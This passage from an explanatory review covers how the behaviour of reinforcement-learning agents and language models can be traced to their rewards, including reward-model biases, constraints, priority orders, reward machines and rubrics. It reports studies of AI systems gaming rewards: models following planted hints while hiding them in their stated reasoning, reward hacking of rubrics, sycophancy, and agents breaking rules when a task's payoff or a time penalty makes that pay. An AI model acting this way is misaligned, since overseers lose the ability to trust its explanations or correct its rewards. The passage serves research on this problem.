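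The most direct test is to separate the goals before the owner relies on the explanation, for example by moving the coin or sending the package to a different room. This requires somebody to think of the alternative goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) looks for a training method that finds situations that separate the goals itself. Training usually maximizes the average return, so if levels that separate the two goals are rare, an agent with the wrong goal loses very little. The paper proposes minimizing the agent's largest expected shortfall from the best possible return instead. A level where the agent runs past the coin has a large shortfall, so training concentrates on it even if it is rare.

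They prove that an agent close enough to meeting this second standard can't misgeneralize this way, while one close to the best average can. In their grid-world experiments, methods that seek out large shortfalls were more robust than training on random levels, but did not prevent the failure in every case. The result also depends on the range of levels the training program can generate. If every level it can build has the coin at the end, no level will show a shortfall.

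### Planned policies and learned copies

A planner avoids this problem because it works from the stated cost each time, so when the package is for a room halfway down the corridor, it solves the task for that room. Solving the task again without the charge for private offices shows whether the charge caused the detour. If the planner solves both problems exactly, the answer is exact for its model. The last two conditions then hold by construction, because the planner evaluates the same policy it gives the robot and selected that policy using the computed values.

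In two minor cases, the criteria only partly explain the planner's route. If two routes tie for the lowest cost, the criteria explain why the planner rejected the others but not why it picked one of the two. On large maps, a planner may stop at a good plan before finding the best, so the route depends partly on where the search stopped.

Designers sometimes train a neural network to copy a planner, for instance because the network reacts faster. The planner's explanation may not be true of the copy. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, show how much copies can differ. (Statisticians use "Rashomon effect" to describe cases where models make the same predictions in different ways.) They used a planning program to find the best policy for a taxi that has to complete five jobs before it runs out of fuel, then trained 100 networks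 to imitate it from the same examples, varying only the networks' random starting values.

A single test drive can't show whether two policies behave the same, because passengers appear at random. Gross and colleagues therefore calculated every state that each network could reach from the start, with all the probabilities. Eighty-two of the 100 networks behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. Many of them still differed internally in how strongly their choices responded to each input, such as fuel or position. The researchers then gave more jobs to five networks that had behaved alike.

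| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

The figures are the chances of completing all the jobs. With nine or more jobs, all five networks always failed, although an optimal policy could still complete ten jobs every time. An owner could have watched the five taxis on the original task for any length of time and had no reason to prefer one.

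The experiment can't show that this is a case of goal misgeneralization, because the networks learned from examples, without a reward, and may have lacked the skill for longer shifts. The measure of what happens inside them is also crude. In all the rankings that Gross and colleagues list, the most important input is a flag for whether the episode is over, which presumably never changes while the taxi still has a decision to make. Such a ranking indicates what a network is sensitive to but does little to explain why the taxi turned left.

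Still, the experiment shows that exactly verifying identical behaviour on one task doesn't settle how a policy will act on a slightly different one. Gross and colleagues note that the same behaviour therefore has several equally valid explanations, with no obvious way to choose between them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already warned that plausible explanations invented afterwards can increase people's trust without being true of the agent's decisions. If a copied policy drives the delivery robot, the explanation "it takes the corridor to keep out of private offices" is true of the planner. To find out whether it is also true of the copy, the designer would have to mark the offices as public on the robot's map and see whether the robot still takes the corridor.

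## Rewards learned from human judgements

People often find it easier to choose between two examples of behaviour than to write a formula for the behaviour they want. For this reason, it is common to use a reward model, a neural network that learns from many such choices to give higher scores to the behaviour people prefer. The agent then maximizes these scores. A designer who wants to know whether an explanation is true of a policy usually starts by reading the reward function, but this doesn't help much when the reward function is a neural network.

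Developers train language models this way because nobody has a formula for a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), judges compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns from their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In the terms used for the robot, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is one action, and the reward comes once, at the end.

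### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

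If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a judge chooses the first is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first answer scores 1 point higher, and to 88% if it scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the network to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. If 88 of 100 judges choose the first answer, the best-fitting difference is about 2 points.

These scores carry less information than a hand-written reward. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of the probabilities, so the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. A score of 4 therefore explains nothing without the score of another answer to the same prompt.

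The size of a difference is also easy to misread, because it measures how consistently judges choose, not how much they care. Suppose 95% of judges prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, but only 60% prefer one that protects a colleague's privacy. The spelling mistake then lowers the reward by about 2.9 points and the breach of privacy by about 0.4. The delivery robot's weights represented trade-offs that the owner would accept, whereas these differences reflect agreement among judges, who may agree most about trivial things.

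The language model is usually trained to maximize the score minus a penalty for drifting away from its behaviour before this stage of training (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*). Some features of an answer may therefore come from the earlier model and not from anything the judges rewarded.

### A choice without its reason

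Suppose an office worker asks a language model where to leave a package for the delivery robot. Answer A is correct and 300 words long, while answer B names the wrong room and is 100 words long. Of 100 judges, 88 choose A. The data contain the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not whether a judge chose A for its accuracy or for its length. Three simple reward models fit these choices equally well.

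| Points for accuracy | Points per 100 words | Chance of choosing A over B | Chance of choosing a correct short answer over a wrong long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 88% | 12% |

The last column shows what happens when only one of the two properties is present. A language model trained on the third reward would learn to write at length and would have no incentive to be correct.

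Different pairs of answers would settle the question, whereas more judges would not. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects such pairs from a public set of human votes. In each pair, people preferred the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that only counts words will get all of these pairs wrong.

Even well-chosen pairs show only which properties correlate with people's choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a judge may choose a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident answer that is wrong. In the first case, the owner's criterion might be thoroughness, which the judge roughly measures by length. The data can't distinguish that judge from one who simply likes long answers.

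The designer could ask judges for the reasons behind their choices. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* collects people's preferences about individual features alongside their overall choice. In its example, somebody picks a mushroom for its colour and shape, which suggests that its weight doesn't matter to them. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) avoids asking people by having a language model guess their reasons afterwards. For each recorded choice, the model picks one likely feature in each of five areas, including style, tone and informativeness. The judges never confirmed that these features were their reasons.

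The judges' preferences may also differ from one another and from the task owner's. If half of them like long answers and half like short ones, a single reward model may learn that length doesn't matter, when it matters to all of them. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates the preferences judges share from those particular to each judge, using two datasets that record such disagreement, one with 1,500 participants from 75 countries and one with 15,000 from five. This helps the owner see whose preferences the reward model reflects, but she still has to decide which judges to follow.

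### What the data and the models reward

Researchers can at least measure which properties of the answers correlate with judges' choices. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this without choosing the properties in advance. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each text with a small number of active features, which people can then try to name. The paper also separates what a dataset can measure from what its judges prefer. For instance, if the two answers in every pair are equally long, the dataset can't reveal even a strong preference about length.

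An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that 5 to 10 concepts, such as answering in several paragraphs with headers, accounted for much of the preference signal in six widely studied datasets. The later paper covers seven datasets and reports that users of LMArena, a website where people vote on answers from competing models, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Few owners would endorse that preference. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the harmful examples, safety improved by 37% with no loss of general performance.

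Test sets for reward models contain cues of this kind too. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the widely used test set RewardBench 2 for simple features that predict which answer is preferred. In one part of the set, nine of the ten strongest features were properties such as length and formatting rather than particular words, and they were associated with rejected answers. In another part, meant to be neutral, length still had an odds ratio of 2.0, which means it doubled the odds of one label. A reward model could therefore get part of its score on such a test without judging the quality of the answers.

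The most direct evidence comes from tests of the reward models themselves. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the model that then led RewardBench 2. For each of many school mathematics questions, they prepared a correct answer of about 171 words, a wrong answer of about 184 words, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. A model that rewards correctness should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

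None of the five did. The oldest model did no better than chance when the answers had their normal lengths, but it favoured the correct answers when they were padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias, often scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. An owner who asks whether her reward model has length bias also needs to know whether it favours long or short answers.

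Hedging also had a large effect. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a blunt wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge. A task owner who values honesty about uncertainty would want the reverse, and training a language model on these scores would reward it for sounding certain.

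Fein and colleagues reduced some of these effects without retraining the reward model. For length, they averaged the model's internal representations of long answers and of short ones, took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length, and removed that component before the model computed its score. This method substantially reduced the effects of length, hedging and the order of the answers. It did not work well for sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) or for a preference for the writing style of particular language models.

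Removing a cue can also remove part of what people wanted. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which two corrections for length weakened the link between score and length but lowered overall accuracy. They also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where judges preferred the longer answer. According to the paper, reward models rely on several correlated cues that each indicate something about quality, so suppressing one can make the model rely more on another. To decide how strongly to correct for length, the designer needs to know when the owner wants a long answer, and the comparison pairs don't record that.

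### Changing the behaviour to see how the reward changes

An owner can learn something about a reward model by comparing the rewards it gives to behaviours that differ in a known way. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) presents a method that automates this for agents that act over many steps. The method takes a recording of an agent's behaviour, selects a moment in it, and generates a different continuation from there. The user sees the original and alternative stretches with their average rewards. If a car that drives straight on averages +4 and one that swerves towards the other lane averages +2, the user may suspect that the reward penalizes swerving.

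Many continuations are possible, so the method searches for the best one by six criteria:

- the two rewards differ substantially;
- the two stretches are otherwise similar;
- the comparison adds something to those already shown;
- it starts at a moment when the agent strongly favours some actions over others;
- the alternative is something an agent with this reward might do;
- both stretches are short.

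Each candidate's score is a weighted sum of the six, which raises the usual problem of choosing weights. Wehner and colleagues suggest trying several sets of weights and keeping the set that is most informative for a particular user.

The method was tested on a grid that represents a burning building, where the agent has to rescue seven people and fight the fire. The reward was learned from demonstrations, but the method also applies to rewards learned from choices between pairs. A small neural network, trained on 800 of the explanations, took the place of human users. It received 46 hand-made measurements of each stretch of behaviour, such as the time spent using an item, and had to predict the rewards of new stretches.

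The network did clearly better with these explanations than with randomly generated ones, but its predictions never correlated with the true rewards above 0.60, which means they explained at most about 36% of the variation. Wehner and colleagues suggest several causes, including that the learned reward was noisy and often differed between apparently similar situations. Of the six criteria, a large difference in reward was the most useful, while keeping the stretches short hardly mattered. Short stretches may matter more for people, who can compare only a few features at once.

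The explanation gives the user two pieces of behaviour and two numbers, and she has to infer the criterion herself. In the driving example, the car that swerves also gets closer to the other lane, so she can't tell which of these lowered the reward. *RewardExplainer* (2026) goes further for language models by proposing reasons in words and testing them with altered answers. From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, it identified six possible ways of earning reward without deserving it. When the researchers used these to build new training data for three reward models, all three did better on two tests of bias. This shows that the reasons reflected something real in how answers were scored, although each is still a hypothesis about the network and not a record of what any judge thought.

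### Letting a person reject the reward

The owner may also use an explanation to correct the reward. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) starts with the example of a car that learned from ranked drives in which the driver always stopped for a person crossing with dogs. No drive includes a dog on its own. The data fit four different rewards: stopping for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. The owner wants the car to stop for people or dogs, but it might learn any of the four.

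1. The agent picks the reward it considers most likely, given the ranked drives.
2. A tester selects a situation from the data and asks for an explanation. The agent shows the reward there and how much each feature, such as "dog", contributed.
3. If the tester rejects the explanation, the agent shows the explanation that another possible reward would give, and the tester says which is closer to the right reasoning.
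4. The agent updates its estimate of the reward and repeats the process until every explanation passes.

The tester sees the person with dogs, notices that "dog" contributes almost nothing, and objects, without needing to think of a dog alone in the road. More drives of the same kind would not have helped. In the experiments, accuracy stopped improving after 128 ranked drives for simple rewards and 1,024 for more complicated ones, but feedback on explanations raised it further.

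If the explanations are random and the tester always answers correctly, each comparison of explanations halves the set of possible rewards on average, so seven comparisons would rule out about 99% of the set. The experiments used 64 comparisons for the simple rewards and 256 for the others.

The form of the explanation matters a good deal. One version showed how strongly each feature affected the reward but not in which direction, so an owner could see that dogs mattered but not whether the car would stop for them or drive at them. In the dog example, agents trained with feedback on these explanations lost 15.6 points on average, compared with 4.2 for agents that had no feedback on explanations and 2.0 for the best possible policy. The paper concludes that any form of explanation improves on learning without one, but this result contradicts that conclusion.

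Of the methods for learned rewards described here, this one comes closest to tracing an explanation back to a criterion the owner holds, because she approves or rejects a reason stated in her own terms. It depends on features that already have names and cover what she cares about. The five test domains were small simulations, and the paper reports no test with human testers. A reward model for language has thousands of unnamed internal features, so someone would first have to find and name the relevant ones.

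### Tracing an answer to its training data

Liu and colleagues look for the judges' choices that led a language model to give a bad answer. They represent the answer by the numbers in the reward model's last layer before the score, and each training pair by the chosen answer's representation minus the rejected answer's. They then add the nearest training pairs one at a time until a weighted average of them matches the bad answer's representation, or comes as close as any weighted average can. Because the score is a linear function of this layer, the answer's score is the same weighted average of the pairs' score differences.

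This explains why the answer scored highly, but not why it scored higher than other answers to the same prompt, and the language model's choice depends on that comparison. To check the explanations, Liu and colleagues trained the reward model to unlearn the selected pairs, then trained the language model further on the prompts it had answered badly. The new answers beat the old ones in 69% to 81% of comparisons, judged by other reward models and by GPT-4. This is indirect evidence that they found the right pairs, because further training on those prompts might have helped anyway.

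When a reward is learned from human judgements, an explanation of the policy can be traced back only as far as the judgement data. Suppose the explanation traces a rambling answer about package collection to three pairs in which judges chose the longer answer. The task owner now knows where to look, and she may recognize a pattern, but she still doesn't know why the judges chose as they did. If the cause were a single mislabelled pair, it would be easier to identify and fix.

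In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis and colleagues (2025) try to compress a set of choices into a short list of written principles that would reproduce them. Such a list may expose the judges' biases. The owner can accept or reject a principle such as "choose the longer answer", which she can't do with three examples. But several lists could reproduce the same choices, just as three reward models fitted the answers about the package.

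### One score for each named attribute

A designer can instead build named criteria into the reward model, so that it scores an answer separately for accuracy, courtesy and so on, and adds up the weighted scores. This is reward decomposition applied to answers. But the scores come from a learned network or another language model, and may not measure the criteria they are named after. If judges give long answers higher marks for accuracy, the "accuracy" score will partly measure length.

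Feature names are least reliable when somebody assigns them after the features have been learned. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model from thousands of automatically discovered features, each with its own weight, and uses GPT-4o to interpret them. One feature with a positive weight is named "Guidance and support". Two of the texts that activate it are a goodbye that ends "Take care!" and an invitation to ask for more help. An owner would probably read the name as "gives useful advice", but the feature may respond mainly to friendly closing phrases. A designer could test this by adding "Take care!" to a useless answer and checking whether the score rises.

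Naming the behaviours that a reward scores in advance can expose a fault that a single score would hide. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a reward as a weighted sum of scores on a written list of behaviours. The preferences came from Gemma, a language model that judged answers by Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how Claude should behave. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. The sign alone showed that Gemma's judgements had not followed this criterion, and the researchers corrected the weight by ruling out positive weights for undesirable behaviours. The resulting model responded less to users' stated opinions.

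This method corrects only the listed behaviours, although a short list also makes the model less able to learn biases that depend on anything else. It assumes that the sycophancy score detects sycophancy. A designer can test this with pairs of answers that differ in one property, as with the robot's reward components.

### Judging robots from video

Reward models now also score robots, usually from a video and the instruction. For the delivery robot, such a model might estimate that the task is 80% done. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested how well these estimates match what actually happened. They labelled 1,117 videos of real robots on 52 tasks and ran 27 evaluators on them, including specialized reward models and general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

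The best evaluators were good at comparing finished attempts, which is useful for selecting training data. For three of them, the highest final score went to the most complete attempt at a task at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random pick. But none reliably detected when the robot lost progress during an attempt. When GPT-6.1 Sol processed whole videos in order, 74% of the setbacks it reported were real, but it detected only 24% of those that occurred. In one video, a robot that was putting books back knocked over the shelf. Five of nine evaluators then removed the credit they had given, while two ended with a higher score than before.

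Wrong placements were even harder to detect. Unlike a dropped object, an object put in the wrong place looks like progress to anyone who hasn't checked the instruction. General-purpose models reported setbacks hardly more often after a wrong placement than at other times, and even the best specialized models caught at most half of these errors. A delivery robot that leaves a package in the wrong office could therefore earn nearly full reward, with the explanation that it completed the delivery.

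A popular measure of evaluator quality hides these faults because it checks whether scores rise over time in successful attempts. A clock that ignores the video gets a perfect 1.000, better than every evaluator. When the camera showed nothing of the task, most evaluators that compared two images at a time still reported progress, and none of the 27 had a way to answer that it couldn't tell. A score of "80% done" may therefore not reflect anything the camera could see.

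### Reasons a language model gives for its own answers

Language models can also explain themselves in words, and many now write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user favoured one option, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted option. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

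In a second experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained a model in six settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned the reward. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. It often gave an elaborate argument for the wrong answer instead. In those five settings, a reader of the reasoning would rarely have learned what training had rewarded.

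Training can change this, at least in similar tests. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) first taught a model to say when a cue in the prompt had influenced it, then trained it on tasks where cues pointed to wrong answers that earned reward. Afterwards, it exploited a cue without saying so in 6% of its answers, compared with 88% for a model that had skipped the first step. In that 88%, the second model gave the answers its reward favoured, but its stated reasons didn't reveal the cues' influence.

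The experimenters in both studies knew what to look for because they had planted the cue, but an owner who reads "I kept this short because you seemed busy" doesn't. She could test the claim by asking the same question without seeming busy and comparing the lengths of the answers. A designer could also check whether the reward model favours short answers in general. If judges also scored the explanations during training, it could have rewarded explanations that sound considerate, whether or not they are true.

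## Writing quality criteria into the specification

A weighted sum and a learned reward model both blend the owner's criteria into one number, and much of the work described so far involves trying to separate them again. A designer can instead keep some criteria separate from the start. There are four common ways to do this, and each provides something different to cite in an explanation.

| Form | What the owner writes | What an explanation can cite |
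|---|---|---|
| Constraint | "At most 0.5 collisions, then the fastest" | The limit that ruled out a route |
| Priority order | "Safety first, then speed" | The criterion on which an option dropped out |
| Rule over time | "Collect, then deliver, and never enter a private area" | The stage the robot had reached |
| Rubric | "Names the right room", "gives the closing time" | The items that a judge marked as met |

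### Constraints

A constrained Markov decision process adds limits to the ordinary model. Besides a reward, each step has one or more costs. The agent maximizes its expected return $J_R^\pi$ while keeping each expected total cost $J_i^\pi$ within a limit $d_i$:

$$\max_\pi J_R^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i^\pi \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

For the delivery robot, the reward is −1 per minute, the cost is 1 per collision and the cost limit is 0.5. The limit rules out the direct route, so the fastest remaining fixed route is the middle one, which the robot would not choose under any collision penalty. The robot can explain that the direct route would save three minutes but exceed the limit, and that no other permitted route is faster. This explanation needs no exchange rate between minutes and collisions.

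The algorithm determines whether the robot takes the middle route. A planner can search the fixed routes directly, as Sukkerd and colleagues' planner does when it looks for alternatives. Many learning algorithms instead use Lagrangian relaxation, which penalizes each collision. During training, the penalty rises while the agent exceeds the collision limit and falls while it is below the limit. The penalty starts at zero, so the robot takes the direct route and the penalty rises. Once the penalty exceeds 12.5 minutes per collision, the robot switches to the detour and the penalty falls again.

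The penalty weight rises while the robot takes the direct route, which exceeds the limit by 0.1, and falls three times as fast while it takes the detour, which is 0.3 below the limit. The robot therefore spends about three quarters of its time on the direct route. This is the random mix described earlier, which meets the limit only on average. The robot never settles on the middle route because no penalty weight makes it the best choice. An owner who wants every delivery to follow a route within her limit has to ask for a fixed route explicitly.

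Limits on averages also permit rare disasters. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* warns that such limits may not be enough when a single violation is severe, and that clinical systems may need checks on individual actions and a clinician with authority to intervene. Other algorithms instead limit the average cost over the worst few percent of outcomes. A limit of zero avoids the problem. If the average number of visits to private offices is zero, the robot never enters one, because the number of visits can't be negative.

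Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposes specifying behaviour directly through constraints built from indicator costs, which are 1 when a stated condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each constraint then limits how often the condition holds, which an owner can state and count more easily than a penalty. Roy also stresses that no reward specification method suits every application.

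### The price of a rule

Designers often write a ban as a large penalty, although *The Evidence Ladder* advises against relying on penalties alone for absolute medical exclusions. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, work out what goes wrong. Their agent chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. It completes the task with probability

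$$\sigma(\theta_T u_T - \theta_C u_C),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that turned score differences into probabilities for reward models. The stakes $u_T$ and $u_C$ measure how much the task is worth and how serious the breach would be. The designer fixes the weights $\theta_T$ and $\theta_C$ in advance.

If $\theta_T$ is positive, the probability of breaking the rule rises with the value of the task and approaches 1. It exceeds one half when $u_T$ is greater than $\theta_C u_C/\theta_T$, which Brennan and colleagues call the rule's price. In their numerical example, the best-fitting weights are 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for conduct, so a rule with conduct stakes of 2.5 has a price of 3.4, even though the people in the model never reward breaking it. Setting $\theta_T$ to zero removes the price, but the agent then completes the task at most half the time, even when people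 nearly always want it to.

The model makes three assumptions about how agents are selected:

- Each generation faces a new situation, independent of earlier ones, and the action that people reward there doesn't depend on what the agents do.
- All copies of an agent face the same situation and the same rewarded action, and only the copies that took this action reproduce.
- There are so many copies that the share taking each action is exact.

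These assumptions support the paper's claims about which agents multiply fastest. The formula implies that a price exists under much weaker assumptions, namely that the task has a positive weight and its value can grow without limit.

In a small building, the robot may never gain enough from driving through an office to outweigh the privacy penalty. If the shortcut never saves more than 40 minutes, a penalty equal to 1,000 minutes keeps the robot out. But if someone later adds a reward worth 5,000 minutes for delivering urgent medicine on time, the robot will drive through an office when that is the only way to meet the deadline, even though the privacy penalty hasn't changed.

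No amount of reward can justify breaking a real ban, but Brennan and colleagues note that a mistaken ban can also do harm, and that an agent can't correct it through experience. If a closed fire door blocks the corridor and the only other way leads through an office the robot is banned from entering, the robot has no permitted route. It can at least report this, and the owner can decide whether to lift the ban.

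### Priority orders

With a strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order, the owner ranks her criteria without giving weights or limits. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that learn to follow such an order. One version keeps a separate Q-value for each criterion and chooses an action as follows.

1. Keep the actions whose value on the first criterion is within a small tolerance of the best.
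2. Among these, keep the actions that are within the tolerance of the best on the second criterion.
3. Continue down the list, then pick any action that remains.

The learning rule for each criterion also uses only the actions that more important criteria allow, so the values don't depend on the robot later doing something those criteria forbid.

Suppose the owner ranks avoiding collisions above saving time, and the robot compares whole routes. Without a tolerance, it takes the 40-minute tour because that route has the fewest expected collisions, 0.1. It rejects the detour, which is 25 minutes faster, because it has 0.1 more expected collisions. Time could decide only between routes with exactly the same expected number of collisions. Such ties are rare, and in a learned agent, small estimation errors would break even a true tie. A criterion can therefore be on the owner's list and never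 affect what the robot does.

A tolerance lets lower-priority criteria affect the choice. With a tolerance of 0.15 collisions, the tour and the detour both remain after the first step, and the robot takes the detour. With 0.45, the middle route remains too, and the robot takes it because it is the fastest of the three. The tolerance works like a limit measured from the best achievable result. Skalse and colleagues consider this an advantage because the designer need not know in advance how safe the robot can be. No route would meet an absolute limit of 0.05 collisions, but the priority order would still select the tour.

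The algorithm's tolerance applies to every action, however, so small losses can add up. The long-run loss in the first criterion is guaranteed only to stay within the tolerance divided by $1-\gamma$. With a tolerance of 0.01 collisions and $\gamma = 0.99$, that bound is one collision. Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent learns the exact order if, among other conditions, the tolerance is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions. They acknowledge that designers generally can't know this gap beforehand. For other tolerances, their guarantee covers only the first two criteria.

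Some owners want a threshold for each criterion, such as "get collisions down to 0.5, then care about time". Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier methods for lexicographic tasks as heuristics without guarantees, some of which fail to reach the goal. The usual recursive equation for Q-values doesn't apply to such tasks. For example, whether the robot may take a risk now depends on how much risk it has already taken, and its location doesn't record that. Tercan and Prabhu propose practical fixes and a new algorithm, which they say has the potential to solve these problems.

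Explanations from a priority order are easy to trace because each rejected option is ruled out by one named criterion. The robot can report that it rejected the detour for having 0.1 more expected collisions and did not consider time. An owner who learns that this added 25 minutes may well realize that she never meant "safety first" so strictly.

### Rules over time

Limits and priorities are based on comparing totals, but some criteria concern the order of events. A reward machine, the diagram of stages introduced earlier, can express these. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, point out that people usually have to program the reward anyway, so they might as well give the agent the reward's structure. For "collect the package, then deliver it, and never enter a private area", the machine could look like this:

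| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| To collect | Picks up the package | Carrying | 0 |
| Carrying | Reaches the recipient | Delivered (end) | 1 |
| To collect or Carrying | Enters a private area | Rule broken (end) | 0 |

All other events leave the stage unchanged and earn no reward, so the robot gains nothing by reaching the recipient without the package. The robot's state now includes both its location and the stage, so its policy can prescribe different actions at the same location depending on the stage.

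Explanations can also refer to the stage. Suppose the robot turns left at the lift on its way to collect the package and right when carrying it. "It turned right because it already had the package" explains the difference, which the robot's location can't, and anybody can check whether it had the package by looking at it. The explanation for the detour would be that entering an office would have moved the machine to "Rule broken", after which the robot could no longer earn any reward.

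The designer could write the same wish in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events:

$$\mathbf{F}\big(\text{collected} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{delivered}\big) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{private}.$$

$\mathbf{F}$ means "now or at some later time", $\mathbf{G}$ means "now and at all later times", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not". Toro Icarte and Klassen note that reward machines can express loops, sequences, conditions and properties typical of this logic. The formula above differs from the machine in that it forbids private areas for ever, while the machine stops at delivery and so lets the robot cut through an office on its way back.

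With the rewards in the table, the robot never gains by breaking the rule, but adding a small time penalty can change this. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.01 per second to make the robot prompt, and the robot picks up the package 200 seconds away from the recipient. Delivering it brings a reward of 1 and a time penalty of 2, for a return of −1. Driving into an office 5 seconds away ends the run with a return of only −0.05, so the robot does best by breaking the rule to end the penalty early. Using discounting instead of a time penalty to encourage promptness would avoid this.

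The rule may also be impossible to satisfy. If the recipient sits in a private office, no policy can earn the reward, so every policy scores zero and the robot has no incentive to stay out of other offices either. The owner presumably meant to exempt the recipient's office, but somebody has to write that exemption into the machine.

Toro Icarte and Klassen report that agents using the machine's structure learn from less experience and find better policies. These results concern learning and don't show whether an owner would understand the stages.

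### Rubrics for language models

A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good answer, often specific to one prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote 7 to 20 items for each prompt and labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, another language model judges whether an answer meets each item. If $c_j$ is 1 for an item that is met and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is its weight, the reward is

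$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

Suppose an office worker asks where to leave a package, and the rubric has four items: the answer names the right room (1.0), gives its closing time (0.7), is polite (0.3) and doesn't reveal the recipient's whereabouts (0.9). An answer that names the wrong room but meets the other three items gets 1.9 of 2.9 points, or 0.66. An impolite answer that names the right room and doesn't reveal the recipient's whereabouts, but omits the closing time, also gets 0.66. The owner could tell the two answers apart from a list of the items met, but the language model is trained on the same number in both cases.

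Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. Their best method improved on a judge that rates answers from 1 to 10 by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test. In a separate comparison on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, rubrics written by people led to a score of 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers and 32.0% for those it wrote without reference answers.

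In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10 instead of using the weighted sum, which leaves no record of how it weighed the items. GPT-4o-mini judged answers both in training and on HealthBench, so the HealthBench result cannot rule out that the trained model merely learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. The multiple-choice result is less vulnerable to this problem.

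A smaller experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) used the separate scores. After training on prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each, a model's average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and its answers became a third shorter. These results come from the same 81 prompts that the researchers used to choose the best version of the model, so they probably overstate the improvement.

### How models exploit rubrics

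*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reported that models trained to satisfy checklists sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured two separate causes of such failures: mistakes by the judge and gaps in the rubric.

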